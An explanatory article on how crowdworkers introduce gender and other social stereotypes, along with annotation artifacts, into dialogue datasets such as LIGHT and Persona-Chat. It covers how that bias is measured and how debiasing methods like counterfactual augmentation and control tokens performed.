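# Bias in crowdsourced dialogue datasets and methods for removing it

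## How crowdworkers write dialogue data, and two meanings of bias

A crowdsourced dialogue dataset is a collection of conversations that people write for pay so that developers can train chatbots on them. These crowdworkers take on small writing or labeling tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and earn a fee for each one. Before such datasets existed, chatbots learned mostly from film subtitles, Twitter and Reddit. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that a model that learns from thousands of speakers at once averages over them and ends up with no consistent personality. Crowdworkers could write conversations to developers' specifications, but they also relied on their own stereotypes and shortcuts, and a chatbot can learn both from their text. From 2019 on, researchers tried various ways of cleaning the data or adjusting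 training to compensate for its faults.

### How a dialogue gets written

Zhang and colleagues built the Persona-Chat dataset using a procedure that became a model for later datasets. They first asked workers to write personas, short descriptions of a character for a speaker to play. Each persona had five sentences of at most 15 words each. The only example they gave was a vegetarian who likes swimming and the band Maroon 5 and whose father used to work for Ford. This produced 1,155 personas. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona that somebody else had written, and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other. Neither could see the other's persona. In an early trial, the workers talked too much about their own characters, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them. The finished dataset has 10,907 conversations, so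 each persona was used about 19 times on average, and many workers had to act out what one worker had written.

In *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*, Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019) left even more to the workers. Workers wrote nearly all of the fantasy world in the dataset, LIGHT: 663 locations, the characters who live in them, a persona of three to five sentences for each character, and 10,777 dialogues between two characters who meet in one of the locations. Workers at each stage built on what earlier workers had written. One worker described a graveyard and put a gravedigger in it, a worker in a later task made the gravedigger a lonely, badly paid laborer whom people shun, and a dialogue could start from that persona. A stereotype can therefore enter at several points. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) examine three of them separately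 for gender bias: how many characters are male or female, what the personas contain, and what the characters say to each other.

The number of writers also matters. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three crowdsourced datasets of questions and sentence pairs. In CommonsenseQA, five of the 132 workers wrote about 70 percent of the examples. A language model could identify those five from their writing alone, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by as much as 23 points when the test questions came from workers whose writing was not in the training data, because the model had partly learned the habits of particular workers. None of the three is a dialogue dataset, but workers who improvise a conversation have at least as much room for personal habits.

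Ten thousand conversations is a small dataset for training a language model. Developers therefore usually train a model on a large amount of web text first and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Dinan and colleagues started with a model trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples to write a comment given the thread above it. They then fine-tuned it on the 110,877 utterances in LIGHT's training set, roughly one for every 20,000 Reddit examples. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained the chatbot BlenderBot in the same order, first on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and then on crowdsourced conversations that display personality, knowledge and empathy.

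The small dataset has a large influence for its size because it comes last and shows the model what sort of reply to give. Roller and colleagues found that small models with this fine-tuning could match or beat larger ones without it. They also report that it can reduce the toxicity a model picks up from web text. So crowdworkers' writing may be much less toxic than the web text and still contain stereotypes. When a finished chatbot produces a stereotyped reply, it is impossible to tell from the reply alone whether the stereotype came from Reddit or from the crowdworkers.

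### Social bias and annotation artifacts

"Dataset bias" can mean either social bias or annotation artifacts. A social bias is a difference in how groups of people are represented or treated, including stereotypes. An annotation artifact is an unintended pattern in the data that lets a model find the right answer without solving the task. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) uses "biases" and "artifacts" interchangeably, as a footnote states, and cites a study of stereotypes in the same list as several studies of artifacts.

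Both kinds of bias appear in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a much-studied dataset. SNLI contains no dialogue, but its crowdworkers did similar work. Each read the caption of a photo and wrote three sentences: one definitely true of the photo (labeled "entailment"), one that might be true ("neutral"), and one definitely false ("contradiction"). A model is then given the caption and one of the sentences and has to choose the label.

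*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple classifier chose the right label 67 percent of the time without seeing the captions, although the labels depend on them. Always choosing the most common label would score 34 percent. The classifier did better because the workers had taken shortcuts. To write something false, they used "nobody" or "no", said that people were sleeping, or, since many of the photos showed dogs, mentioned a cat. To write something true, they replaced "dog" with "animal", which they may well have copied from the example in their instructions. These habits don't harm any group of people, but they make a high score on SNLI weak evidence that a model can reason.

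Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, had already searched the same sentences for stereotypes. They used pointwise mutual information, defined for two words *a* and *b* as

log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ]

which is zero when the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and rises as they occur together more often. For captions with the word "women", the words that stood out in the workers' sentences included "husbands" and "gossip". For "men" they included "engineers" and "supervisors". Some single sentences needed no statistics: given a caption about Muslim worshipers marching toward Mecca, a worker wrote that the Muslims were terrorists. The gender stereotypes looked strongest in the sentences that only had to be possibly true, and Rudinger and colleagues suspect that so loose an instruction invites them. If they are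 right, dialogue should be at least as exposed, since "chat naturally" is looser still.

A word can be both an artifact and a stereotype. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave language models part of the SNLI task, with nearly the same instructions the crowdworkers had. Four in five of the sentences that GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote with the word "dress" were contradictions, so the word strongly predicts the label. "Dress" was also among the ten words most closely tied to "woman". Replacing the crowdworkers with models did not remove the shortcuts. With the captions hidden, a stronger classifier than the one in the 2018 study scored 72 percent on the crowdworkers' sentences and between 86 and 96 percent on the models' sentences.

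Fixing one problem can leave the other in place, as an invented example with the same word shows. Suppose 100 sentences contain "dress", all about women, and 80 are contradictions, 10 neutral and 10 entailments. Deleting 70 of the contradictions leaves 10 sentences under each label, so the word no longer predicts the label, but all 30 sentences are still about women. If half the original sentences under each label are instead rewritten to be about men, "dress" is no longer associated with women, but it still signals a contradiction 80 percent of the time.

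Sometimes one repair will help with both kinds of bias, because the stereotype is itself the shortcut, but how often that happens has to be measured. Gururangan and colleagues stress that an artifact is a problem with the distribution of examples and doesn't make any particular example incorrect, whereas the sentence about terrorists is objectionable whatever its effect on the distribution of labels. Deleting examples to fix an artifact can also create a new skew. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes "no" a sign that a sentence is *not* a contradiction.

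Conversations don't have such labels, but they have their own artifacts. A common test asks a model to pick the real reply from 20 candidates, given a persona and the conversation so far. If workers tend to repeat their personas, the model can find the real reply by matching words. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this. Their software rejected messages that copied the persona, and a second group of workers rewrote the personas, so that "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

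*Dual Task Framework for Improving Persona-grounded Dialogue Dataset* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers still tend to paraphrase their assigned personas. A worker whose persona is a doctor will write "I work as a doctor" rather than, say, mention the hospital. The paper's remedy, which it calls debiasing, uses a model to add persona sentences that fit what the speaker says. With it, a chatbot picked the real reply 93.1 percent of the time, up from 81.4, and its rate of contradictory replies fell from 7.5 to 2.7 percent. These results are good, but this kind of bias has nothing to do with stereotypes. Neither score would have to change if every doctor in the data were a man and every nurse a woman.

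"Adversarial" can also refer to three different techniques. Adversarial filtering removes or replaces examples that a model predicts too easily, as in the AFLite algorithm of Le Bras and colleagues. Adversarial learning trains a model so that a second model cannot detect a given property, such as gender, in its output. In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples on which a current model fails.

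### Measuring social bias in a conversation

The cheapest method is to count words. Dinan and colleagues took an existing list of gendered words ("king", "she", "grandmother" and so on) and computed what they call percent male bias:

percent male bias = 100 × male-gendered words / (male-gendered words + female-gendered words)

A text with equal numbers of both scores 50. LIGHT scores 73.

Suppose a traveler at an inn asks, "Has the king returned with his army?" The innkeeper's wife answers, "The queen expects him tonight," and adds, "I had better finish scrubbing these floors and start on supper." The male words are "king", "his" and "him", and the only female word is "queen". Three of the four gendered words are male, so percent male bias is 75.

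The remark about scrubbing contains no gendered word, so the score is 75 with or without it. Yet it is the stereotyped line of the exchange, because the speaker is a wife and she has been given housework to talk about. If the traveler replied, "My mother and sister will be glad," the exchange would contain three male words and three female ones. The score would drop to a perfect 50, even though the stereotyped line would be unchanged. LIGHT contains a real conversation of this kind, in which a wife talks to a merchant about dust and cleaning and neither of them uses a gendered word.

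The measure is also limited by its word list. The list Dinan and colleagues used lacks "hag" and "wench", both common in LIGHT. Because the measure is a ratio, a long text with a single gendered word scores either 0 or 100, so they also report gendered words as a share of all words. In the invented exchange at the inn, before the traveler's reply, that share is 4 words in 23, or 17 percent, but it never rises much above 2 percent in the six dialogue datasets they counted.

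A classifier, a model that takes a text and returns a score, can go beyond a fixed list. The score might estimate how likely the speaker is to be a woman. Such a model might well rate the scrubbing line as female, but only if it has learned from its training data to associate scrubbing floors with women. The score measures how closely a text fits the associations in that data, so it is useful for detecting stereotypes but a poor guide to who is actually speaking.

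Another approach is to compare a model's outputs on paired sentences that differ only in a person's identity. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of this kind. If a model that rates the mood of a text gives different scores to "I am a Black woman and I love this song" and to the same sentence about a White man, the identity must account for the difference. With a chatbot, a tester can send the same opening line under two names and compare the replies. This reveals unequal treatment even when each reply looks harmless by itself.

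The wording of the test sentences can distort the bias score, though. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) checks for this by rewriting the sentences in ways that should not affect the score, such as using a synonym or changing "the doctor bought" to "the doctor did not buy". If the score changes noticeably, it was partly measuring phrasing.

A safety classifier is a model that labels an utterance as safe or offensive. A chatbot's offensiveness rate is the share of its replies that the classifier labels offensive. This measure works for insults and slurs, but it is less suited to bias expressed politely, as in the example of the wife at the inn.

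Finally, researchers can have people judge the conversations. Dinan and colleagues asked evaluators to compare conversations from two chatbots and choose the one in which the speaker's gender was harder to guess. They had found this more effective than asking directly about sexism or gender bias. Human readers can notice what a word list misses, including signs that the text has been scrubbed. But evaluators who share the stereotypes of the people who wrote the data may see a stereotyped line as ordinary conversation.

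## What crowdworkers wrote in LIGHT and Persona-Chat

The forms that workers filled in to build LIGHT, which Urbanek and colleagues reproduce, show what the workers were reading as they wrote.

On the first form, crowdworkers invented a place in a given category, such as a castle interior or a frozen tundra, and wrote its description and backstory. The example was a throne room lined with "paintings of past kings", where the reigning king likes to impress ambassadors. On the second form, they listed characters who might be in a place. The example was the throne room again, and the king came first in the sample answer. On the third, they wrote a persona, with a hot-tempered bandit as the example. On the fourth, they listed what a character carries, wears and wields. The example was a timid knight ("he couldn't hurt a fly"), and the form included a note that a maid is unlikely to wield anything.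 The maid is the only character in the four forms' instructions whom most readers would take for a woman.

### Characters, personas and dialogues

Dinan and colleagues had Mechanical Turk annotators read the persona of each character the crowdworkers had created and label the character male, female or neutral, using neutral when the persona left the gender open. The annotators labeled 258 characters male, 159 female and 1,460 neutral, or about 1.6 males for every female. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have widened the gap by assuming, for example, that a doctor of unstated gender is a man.

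The personas are more skewed toward men than the cast of characters is. They contain 1,238 references to men and 439 to women, nearly three to one. Dinan and colleagues take this as a sign that workers defined many characters by their relationships to men, and some personas fit that description well. Farmer Bob loves "being close to the earth", while the persona of his wife, who has no name of her own, reads "I help Farmer Bob everyday on the farm." A daughter spends most of her time on household chores, and a son is "spoiled and rich" and likes hide and seek. But the count also includes men outside the family, such as the king in the persona of a villager who does whatever work the king requires.

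The dialogues contain similar material. A queen says that she spends her days "doing embroidery", and another character admires a "sultry wench". The wife who talks to a merchant about dust had a persona in which her family married her off and she cooks and cleans for her husband. The worker who played her kept to the cleaning, and the worker who played the merchant told her that "we should both do our jobs". (She answered "Don't take that tone with me!", so at least one of the two had noticed.)

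Dinan and colleagues conclude that biased personas often lead workers to write even more biased dialogue. They suggest stereotype priming as a possible mechanism, in which reminding people of a stereotype makes them more likely to act on it. This is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of examples. A proper test would give the same workers different personas and compare what they write. The counts are at least consistent with such an effect. Men make up 74 percent of the gendered references in LIGHT's personas, and the percent male bias of its dialogues is 73.4. In ConvAI2, an extended version of Persona-Chat, the two figures are 47 and 50.

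A surplus of male speakers explains only part of the 73.4 percent male share of LIGHT's gendered words. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) counts about 13,000 utterances from male characters, 8,000 from female characters and 83,000 from characters of unknown gender. Men therefore speak 62 percent of the lines whose speaker has a known gender, and they make up the same share of the characters with a known gender. Since the male share is higher among the words than among the speakers, characters of every kind are probably talking about men. In one dialogue that Urbanek and colleagues print, a president and a mayor whose personas don't mention their gender spend most of the conversation worrying about their king.

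Dinan and colleagues computed percent male bias for five other datasets as well:

| Dataset | What the speakers are doing | Gendered words as % of all words | Percent male bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | playing fantasy characters | 0.94 | 73.4 |
| Reddit | commenting on a web forum | 1.32 | 69.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | discussing a topic with the help of Wikipedia | 0.076 | 65.9 |
| Daily Dialog | talking about everyday matters | 1.02 | 59.04 |
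| Empathetic Dialogues | talking about emotional experiences | 2.07 | 53.45 |
| ConvAI2 | getting to know a stranger | 1.28 | 50.05 |

Dinan and colleagues chose LIGHT for their experiments because it had the highest figure in the table. It is an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to how biased crowdsourced dialogue usually is. The table also gives little evidence that paying people to write makes them write about men. Reddit's users, who were unpaid, come second, and crowdworkers wrote the two most balanced datasets. The figure for Wizard of Wikipedia deserves less weight than the others because fewer than one word in a thousand there is gendered, so a modest number of conversations about particular men could raise it.

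### Why annotators flagged so few personas

LIGHT went through several rounds of checking. Urbanek and colleagues told workers on the first form to leave out offensive content. They threw away nearly half of what each early trial produced and revised the tasks until they were discarding less than one in 30. They read at least two dialogues by every worker, which turned up some profanity, and they let workers rate one another. They also removed undergarments from the game because characters could take their clothes off. These checks were for bad English, anachronism, indecency and carelessness, so a well-written persona of a housewife would pass all of them.

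To audit the personas, Dinan and colleagues had three annotators check each one for offensive content. Anyone who marked a persona "offensive" or "maybe offensive" had to say whether it was racist, sexist, classist or something else, and give a reason. Just over 2 percent of the personas were flagged by at least one annotator, or about 40 if that share applies to all 1,877. The researchers removed these personas and the dialogues that used them.

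The annotators had not flagged any of the paper's examples of gender-biased personas. These include a mother of eight who tends to her children all day and keeps "a happy smile"; a "shady lady" who sells sex in a tavern, shares the money with its keeper and expects to die of syphilis; and Farmer Bob's wife. If the researchers picked the examples from the personas left after the removal, none of them could have been flagged. The examples show that stereotyped personas got through, but the audit includes no estimate of how many.

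The low figure probably has a lot to do with the question annotators were asked. A daughter who does chores is not offensive. She is a stereotype because the daughters in this world do chores while the sons play, and an annotator who reads one persona at a time can't see that. The medieval setting makes stereotypes even harder to spot, since a washerwoman looks like accurate period detail. Dinan and colleagues also deliberately gave annotators no definition of sexism, because they doubted that anyone could define the term clearly enough to measure it at scale. They mention a girl whose persona includes "I regularly clean and cook dinner", which struck them as sexist, and they accept that other readers might not notice it.

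The form may also have discouraged flags, because annotators who objected had to choose a category and write an explanation, while those who found nothing wrong could move on. Nobody tested whether it did. A better form would have shown a wife and a husband side by side and asked whether their descriptions could be swapped.

### What balanced counts leave out in ConvAI2

According to *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (2024), ConvAI2 adds 100 personas and 1,015 dialogues to Persona-Chat for use in evaluation. ConvAI2 is close to gender-balanced on the measures that show LIGHT to be lopsided. Dinan and colleagues count 1,109 female, 1,048 male and 4,214 neutral characters, and the personas refer to women 1,283 times and to men 1,148 times. The character total is several times the number of personas that workers wrote, so it apparently includes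 repeats. Men and women have about 22,000 utterances each.

Two sample personas from Zhang and colleagues show what gender labels and counts of gendered words can miss. One speaker loves the beach and horses, is on a diet, has just had a manicure and has a dad with a car dealership. The other plays fantasy video games, has a computer science degree, is shy, builds model spaceships and has a mother who is a doctor. Neither persona states a gender, so a careful annotator would label both neutral. The only gendered words are "dad" and "mother", so the percent male bias is exactly 50. Most readers will still picture the first speaker as a woman and the second as a man. The count also doesn't reflect that a mother who is a doctor goes against a stereotype.

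A dataset can also have equal numbers of male and female words for reasons unrelated to equal treatment. Another persona in the same paper contains the line "My wife does not like me anymore". The speaker is probably a man, but "wife" counts as a female word. A dataset in which husbands and wives complain about each other could therefore have even counts.

The missing information concerns the other words, the ones that no list marks as male or female. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* has a simple way of finding them, which its authors applied to Wikipedia biographies. For each verb, adjective and adverb that occurs more than 500 times, they computed

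p(word | gender) / p(word)

which is above 1 when the word is more common in biographies of that gender than in the collection as a whole. Among the words with the highest ratios for women were "kissing", "cooking", "emotionally" and "blonde". Among those for men were "presiding", "oversee", "finance" and "factual". A collection with exactly as many biographies of women as of men could produce the same lists. The method is crude, since the women's list also includes "towed" and "aground", presumably because people call ships "she". But it would be easy to run on ConvAI2 with the existing labels for speakers.

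Another check would compare the professions and genders of Persona-Chat's personas to see, for example, whether nurses are mostly women and engineers mostly men. The labels for this already exist. *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* reports that researchers have labeled 1,147 of the personas with a profession, 1,316 with a gender and 2,302 with a family status.

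ConvAI2 has about as many women as men, but no study seems to have checked its personas for stereotypes. *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems* (2021) tests finished chatbots rather than the dataset. It gives them personas from different demographic groups and compares how harmful their replies are.

### The setting and the act of playing someone else

Several of the same researchers at Facebook collected both LIGHT and Persona-Chat on Mechanical Turk, and they modeled LIGHT's personas on Persona-Chat's. If crowdworkers had the same preference for male characters in every task, it should appear in both datasets. The most obvious difference between the datasets is the setting.

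Urbanek and colleagues chose fantasy because they believed workers would share an understanding of fantasy worlds, and they wanted that understanding to give the data some continuity. Unfortunately, it also includes gendered roles such as kings, knights and serving wenches. The forms gave workers a further reason to stay close to convention. Workers had to avoid anything that "wouldn't exist in a medieval setting", and the researchers might reject work that broke the rules. A worker who was unsure whether a female blacksmith would be accepted had an incentive to make the blacksmith a man.

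Dinan and colleagues also consider the setting a likely cause, and they add in the preprint that people who invent a world don't have to reproduce the inequalities of the past. This explanation fits the counts but is still a conjecture, because LIGHT and Persona-Chat differ in other ways. Persona-Chat workers invented ordinary present-day people and could base them on themselves or people they knew, while few LIGHT workers had probably met anyone in a role such as gravedigger. To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers would have to give comparable workers the same forms, with a medieval world in one version and a modern one in the other.

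Workers in both datasets write in the first person as somebody else, and there is better evidence about the effect of this. *Marked Personas* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which White and Black Americans described themselves, first as they were and then as if they were of another race. Of the four kinds of text, the portrayals by people who imagined being Black contained the most stereotypes and generalizations. Crowdworkers who invent a persona are always imagining being someone else, and Zhang and colleagues told theirs not to use real personal information. However, the experiment was about race, so it is not direct evidence about gender or about conversations.

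Stereotypes may also make a character more believable. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), readers tried to tell personas written by people from personas written by language models. They found many of both kinds stereotypical or generic. They tended to attribute the less stereotypical ones to people, but found some of these harder to believe because they lacked familiar traits. A worker who wants a persona to be accepted on a quick reading therefore has some reason to use familiar traits.

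### Instructions and examples

The most direct evidence that crowdworkers add stereotypes of their own comes from the sentences in SNLI that Rudinger and colleagues studied. Workers wrote these sentences after receiving a photo caption, so a stereotype could come from the caption or from the worker. To separate the two, Rudinger and colleagues counted pairs of one word from the caption and one from the worker's sentence. When "women" in the caption is paired with "gossip" in the sentence, the worker added the gossip. They also tested whether such pairs could be due to chance, correcting for the large number of pairs. In the sentences that only had to be possibly true, "gossip" and "husbands" for women and "engineers" for men passed at the strictest level they used, one in a thousand, but "supervisors" for men did not.

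SNLI also allows a comparison that LIGHT does not, because each worker wrote three sentences for the same caption, each under a different instruction. When the sentence had to be true, the words most closely associated with "women" were mostly synonyms and clothes, such as "ladies", "females" and "scarves". When it only had to be possible, they included "actresses", "gossip", "husbands" and "nuns". This is good evidence that the instruction affects how much stereotyping ends up in the text, but not proof, because Rudinger and colleagues compared the lists by eye, and a sentence that has to be true leaves less room for invention of any kind.

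Workers also wrote biased sentences when asked to write something false. For a caption about an African American man looking at meat on a rack, one worker wrote that a black man was in jail. A reviewer of Rudinger and colleagues' paper suggested that some workers took the instruction as a request to be outrageous. The researchers mention this along with other possible reasons, including the workers' backgrounds, political views and anonymity, and call all of them speculative.

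Instructions for crowdworkers usually include examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined how far these examples shape the data in 14 datasets, most of them collections of questions. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the examples workers had seen, then searched for it in what the workers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 73 percent of the examples and about 61 percent of the data. One of the 14 datasets, ClariQ, comes from conversation and contains questions that an assistant might ask to clarify what a user wants. "Are you", "would you" or "do you" appeared in 72 percent of its 18 examples and 85 percent of the questions in its training set.

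This kind of overlap might only reflect the task, since questions about duration often begin with "how long" whatever the examples look like. To test this, Parmar and colleagues had ten people write questions from the instructions of two datasets, with or without the examples. "How long" made up 68 percent of the duration questions with examples and 38 percent without them. For the other dataset, "what is the name" fell from 32 percent to 8 percent when the examples were removed. In both cases, people used roughly twice as many different patterns without the examples.

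So examples change what people write, at least in their choice of words. The experiment did not measure stereotypes, and its ten participants were graduate students in language processing, who may be more or less suggestible than crowdworkers. It is a reasonable guess that the kings on LIGHT's forms led to kings in the data, but nobody has tested it. Persona-Chat's workers may have been influenced in the same way. They saw one example, in which the speaker's father used to work for Ford, and one of the two sample personas in the paper mentions a dad with a car dealership. One case is not proof, but anyone with the data could count how many personas mention a father in the car trade.

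Showing workers more examples may not help. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' text than in the examples, and workers on most of those five had seen a relatively large number of examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples instead. Developers could keep a growing pool of diverse examples and show each worker a different random selection.

When Dinan and colleagues collected new characters to repair LIGHT, they showed workers an example adventurer whose persona began "I am a woman passionate about exploring a world". They asked for "strong and diverse descriptions" and told workers to avoid anything hateful, offensive or stereotypical. The workers still created three times as many male characters as female ones. If they had simply copied the example's content, they would have created more women than men. Workers may copy an example's phrasing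 more readily than the sex of its character.

The new ratio is steeper than the 1.6 to 1 of the original cast, but the two are hard to compare. Many of the original names, such as "queen" or "wife", already specified a gender. The new examples used names like "adventurer" that don't, and writers may picture a man by default. There was also no control group working without the special instructions, so the instructions may have helped somewhat and still left a large imbalance. The paper reports the ratio without the underlying counts. According to the text, the researchers excluded every new male persona, but the results table lists 120 new male characters and 151 new female ones.

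### The workers themselves

Dinan and colleagues attribute the three-to-one result to the "inherent gender biases" of the available workers. This explanation has the least evidence behind it. The audit does not compare male writers with female ones, younger with older, or workers from different countries. Any of these comparisons would require a short questionnaire when workers sign up.

LIGHT's dialogue writers were also a selected group. Urbanek and colleagues admitted only workers who passed a test on how to use the game. They barred workers who regularly took more than two minutes over a message, even if they wrote well, because slow replies made their partners lose interest. This selection could change the mix of people in either direction, and its effect on the content is unknown.

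Describing "the workers" as a group is also risky, because a few of them may have written most of the text. Geva and colleagues showed that who wrote each question affected model accuracy in the datasets they studied. Telling a model which worker had written each question raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2 to 56.4 percent. To test whether low scores on a particular worker's questions only meant that the questions were hard, they moved a small part of that worker's output into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the rest of that worker's questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. Difficulty alone would not explain this rise, so the model must have been learning the worker's habits.

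The effect was faint in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. A model had trouble recognizing even the most productive MNLI workers. The dataset's size (over 400,000 examples by 380 workers) and more even division of labor may both have weakened the effect. Geva and colleagues measured accuracy and did not look at stereotypes, so their result supports the general claim that prolific writers influence a dataset, but it doesn't show whether they introduced gender stereotypes into LIGHT.

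They could easily have done so, as an invented case shows. Suppose that 100 workers create characters and that five of them write 70 percent of the total, as in CommonsenseQA. Those five make two of every three characters male, and the other 95 write equal numbers of men and women. The male share of the cast is then

0.70 × 2/3 + 0.30 × 1/2 ≈ 0.62

which is almost exactly the share among LIGHT's gendered characters, although 95 of the 100 writers had no preference at all. The same total would result if all 100 leaned slightly toward men. The remedies are different, since a cap on how much each person may write would fix the first problem and do nothing for the second. Geva and colleagues could study the question because their three datasets record who wrote each example. An anonymous worker number beside every persona would make the same analysis possible for dialogue.

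## Three repairs for LIGHT and an independent replication

Dinan and colleagues tried three repairs on LIGHT. They swapped the gendered words in existing dialogues, paid crowdworkers to write new characters and conversations, and trained the model with tokens that indicate which kinds of gendered words each reply contains. They tested each repair alone and then all three together.

### Swapping gendered words

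Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of training examples with each gendered word swapped for its counterpart. Dinan and colleagues copied every dialogue in LIGHT (in the preprint, only those containing a gendered word) and used a program with a list of word pairs to swap the words in the copies, turning "grandmother" into "grandfather" and "she" into "he". They then trained the model on the originals and copies together. If the list covered every gendered word, the combined data would have exactly as many male words as female ones, because each "king" in an original would have a "queen" in the copy.

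Suppose a character in LIGHT replied, "The wench mends my husband's shirts while he rides to war." The program would add a copy that reads, "The wench mends my wife's shirts while she rides to war." The copy adds a woman who rides to war, and LIGHT needs more women in such roles. But "wench" is not on the program's list of words to swap, so a wench does the mending in both versions, and the model trains on that stereotype twice.

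Some copies also come out ungrammatical. "Her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", so a program that replaces one word at a time will sometimes write "I told his the news". Dinan and colleagues name bad grammar and incomplete lists as the weaknesses of CDA, and they brought in people to avoid both.

### New characters and new dialogues

Dinan and colleagues call their second repair positive-bias data collection. Workers first swapped the gender of existing characters by hand. For example, a worker given a king wrote a queen with otherwise the same persona. They also swapped the gender of other people mentioned in the persona, so a woman described in relation to her father became a man described in relation to his mother. Other workers wrote new personas from scratch, and despite the instructions they produced three men for every woman.

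With these additions, men's share of the gendered references in LIGHT's personas fell from 74 to 53 percent. The paper's text gives the number of added characters as 2,629, but its table adds up to 2,979. The difference of 350 equals the number of male characters added, so the smaller figure may leave them out. In that case, women would outnumber men in the enlarged cast by 646 to 258.

Workers then played the characters in 507 new dialogues with 6,658 utterances, about 6 percent of LIGHT's original size. The researchers chose more female than male characters for this stage. They told workers to be mindful of gender bias and to assume that the genders were equal socially, economically and politically. They point out that workers can follow such an instruction only because LIGHT's world is fictional.

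### Control tokens

The third repair, bias-controlled training, leaves the dialogues unchanged. A program checks each reply in the training data for female and male words and adds one of four control tokens to the model's input. The model trains on the conversation so far, the token and the reply, and learns which kind of reply goes with each token. A user can then choose a token to request, for example, a reply without gendered words.

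| What the token indicates about the reply | Share of LIGHT's test replies (%) |
|---|---|
| No gendered words | 60.65 |
| Male words only | 27.21 |
| Female words only | 7.61 |
| Both | 4.63 |

The invented line about the husband's shirts contains "husband" and "he", so it gets the token for male words only, and its CDA copy gets the token for female words only. Neither token reflects the word "wench". A shorter line, "The wench mends the shirts", would get the token for no gendered words, and the model would learn it as an example of a neutral reply.

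### Results on LIGHT

All five models started from the same network of about 87 million parameters, trained on Reddit. The baseline was then trained on the unmodified LIGHT dataset. Three other models each used one repair, and the fifth used all three.

Each model then replied to the conversations in LIGHT's test set. Dinan and colleagues compared these replies with the reference replies, the ones that crowdworkers had actually written. They measured similarity with the F1 score:

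F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the model's reply that also appear in the reference reply, and recall is the share of words in the reference reply that the model used. Scores are low even for good models because a line of conversation can have many reasonable replies.

| Model | Percent male bias where the reference has only female words | Percent male bias where the reference has only male words | Gendered words as % of all words where the reference has none | F1 on all replies |
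|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.99 | 90.26 | 2.37 | 11.42 |
| CDA | 56.18 | 68.57 | 0.88 | 11.62 |
| New characters and dialogues | 72.1 | 86.43 | 2.76 | 10.44 |
| Control tokens | 2.69 | 98.08 | 0.14 | 11.38 |
| All three | 7.13 | 97.94 | 0.14 | 11.99 |

When the crowdworker had used only female words, nearly 78 percent of the baseline's gendered words were male. In one of these conversations, a character introduces herself as Abigail, and the baseline replies, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom." The combined model replies, "i am the queen's daughter!"

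CDA brought the figure down to 56 percent. It also more than halved the number of gendered words, which is surprising because swapping words doesn't remove any. The reason may be that the models used beam search, which looks for the most probable reply instead of drawing words at random. For example, the baseline might give "king" a probability of 0.3 at some point in a sentence and "traveler" 0.2. If CDA splits the 0.3 evenly between "king" and "queen", each has 0.15, and "traveler" becomes the most probable word.

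The new characters and dialogues had a small effect by themselves. In Dinan and colleagues' table, the model with the new dialogues used more gendered words than the baseline and lost about a point of F1, although they write that each repair improved on the baseline in gendered words, male bias and F1. The combined model had the highest F1. They argue that more data alone does not explain this, since the model with the new dialogues also had more data than the baseline and did worse.

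The researchers also ran a safety classifier on the replies. It flagged 14.25 percent of the baseline's replies, 13.0 percent of the crowdworkers' and 10.37 percent of the combined model's. By this measure, the combined model was less offensive than the crowdworkers whose writing it had learned from. They did not report the rate for each repair separately.

For the human evaluation, crowdworkers held 100 conversations with the baseline model and 100 with the combined model, which was given the token for no gendered words. Evaluators found it harder to guess the gender of the combined model's speaker, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). They found the two models about equally engaging. There had been a concern that the combined model would be less engaging, because a model might avoid gendered words by replacing "witch" with a duller word like "person".

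### Did training make the bias worse?

Dinan and colleagues conclude that the baseline amplified the bias in LIGHT, citing the 78 percent figure, but that figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The model doesn't have access to the reference reply. If it used male words 73 percent of the time in every conversation, as LIGHT does overall, it would also score 73 percent where the reference has only female words, which is only slightly below 78.

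The overall percentage is a better test. The paper does not give one for the models' replies, but its tables contain enough to estimate it:

overall male share = Σ (s × g × m) / Σ (s × g)

Here *s* is the share of test replies in one of the four groups, *g* is the share of words in that group that are gendered, and *m* is the male share of those gendered words. The estimate assumes that replies in all four groups are about equally long. It is 88 percent for the baseline and 74 percent for the crowdworkers' replies, which is close to the 73.4 percent for LIGHT as a whole. By the original paper's counts, the model amplified the imbalance.

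Beam search could produce such an increase by itself. If "king" has a probability of 60 percent and "queen" 40 percent, a procedure that picks the most probable word will output "king" every time.

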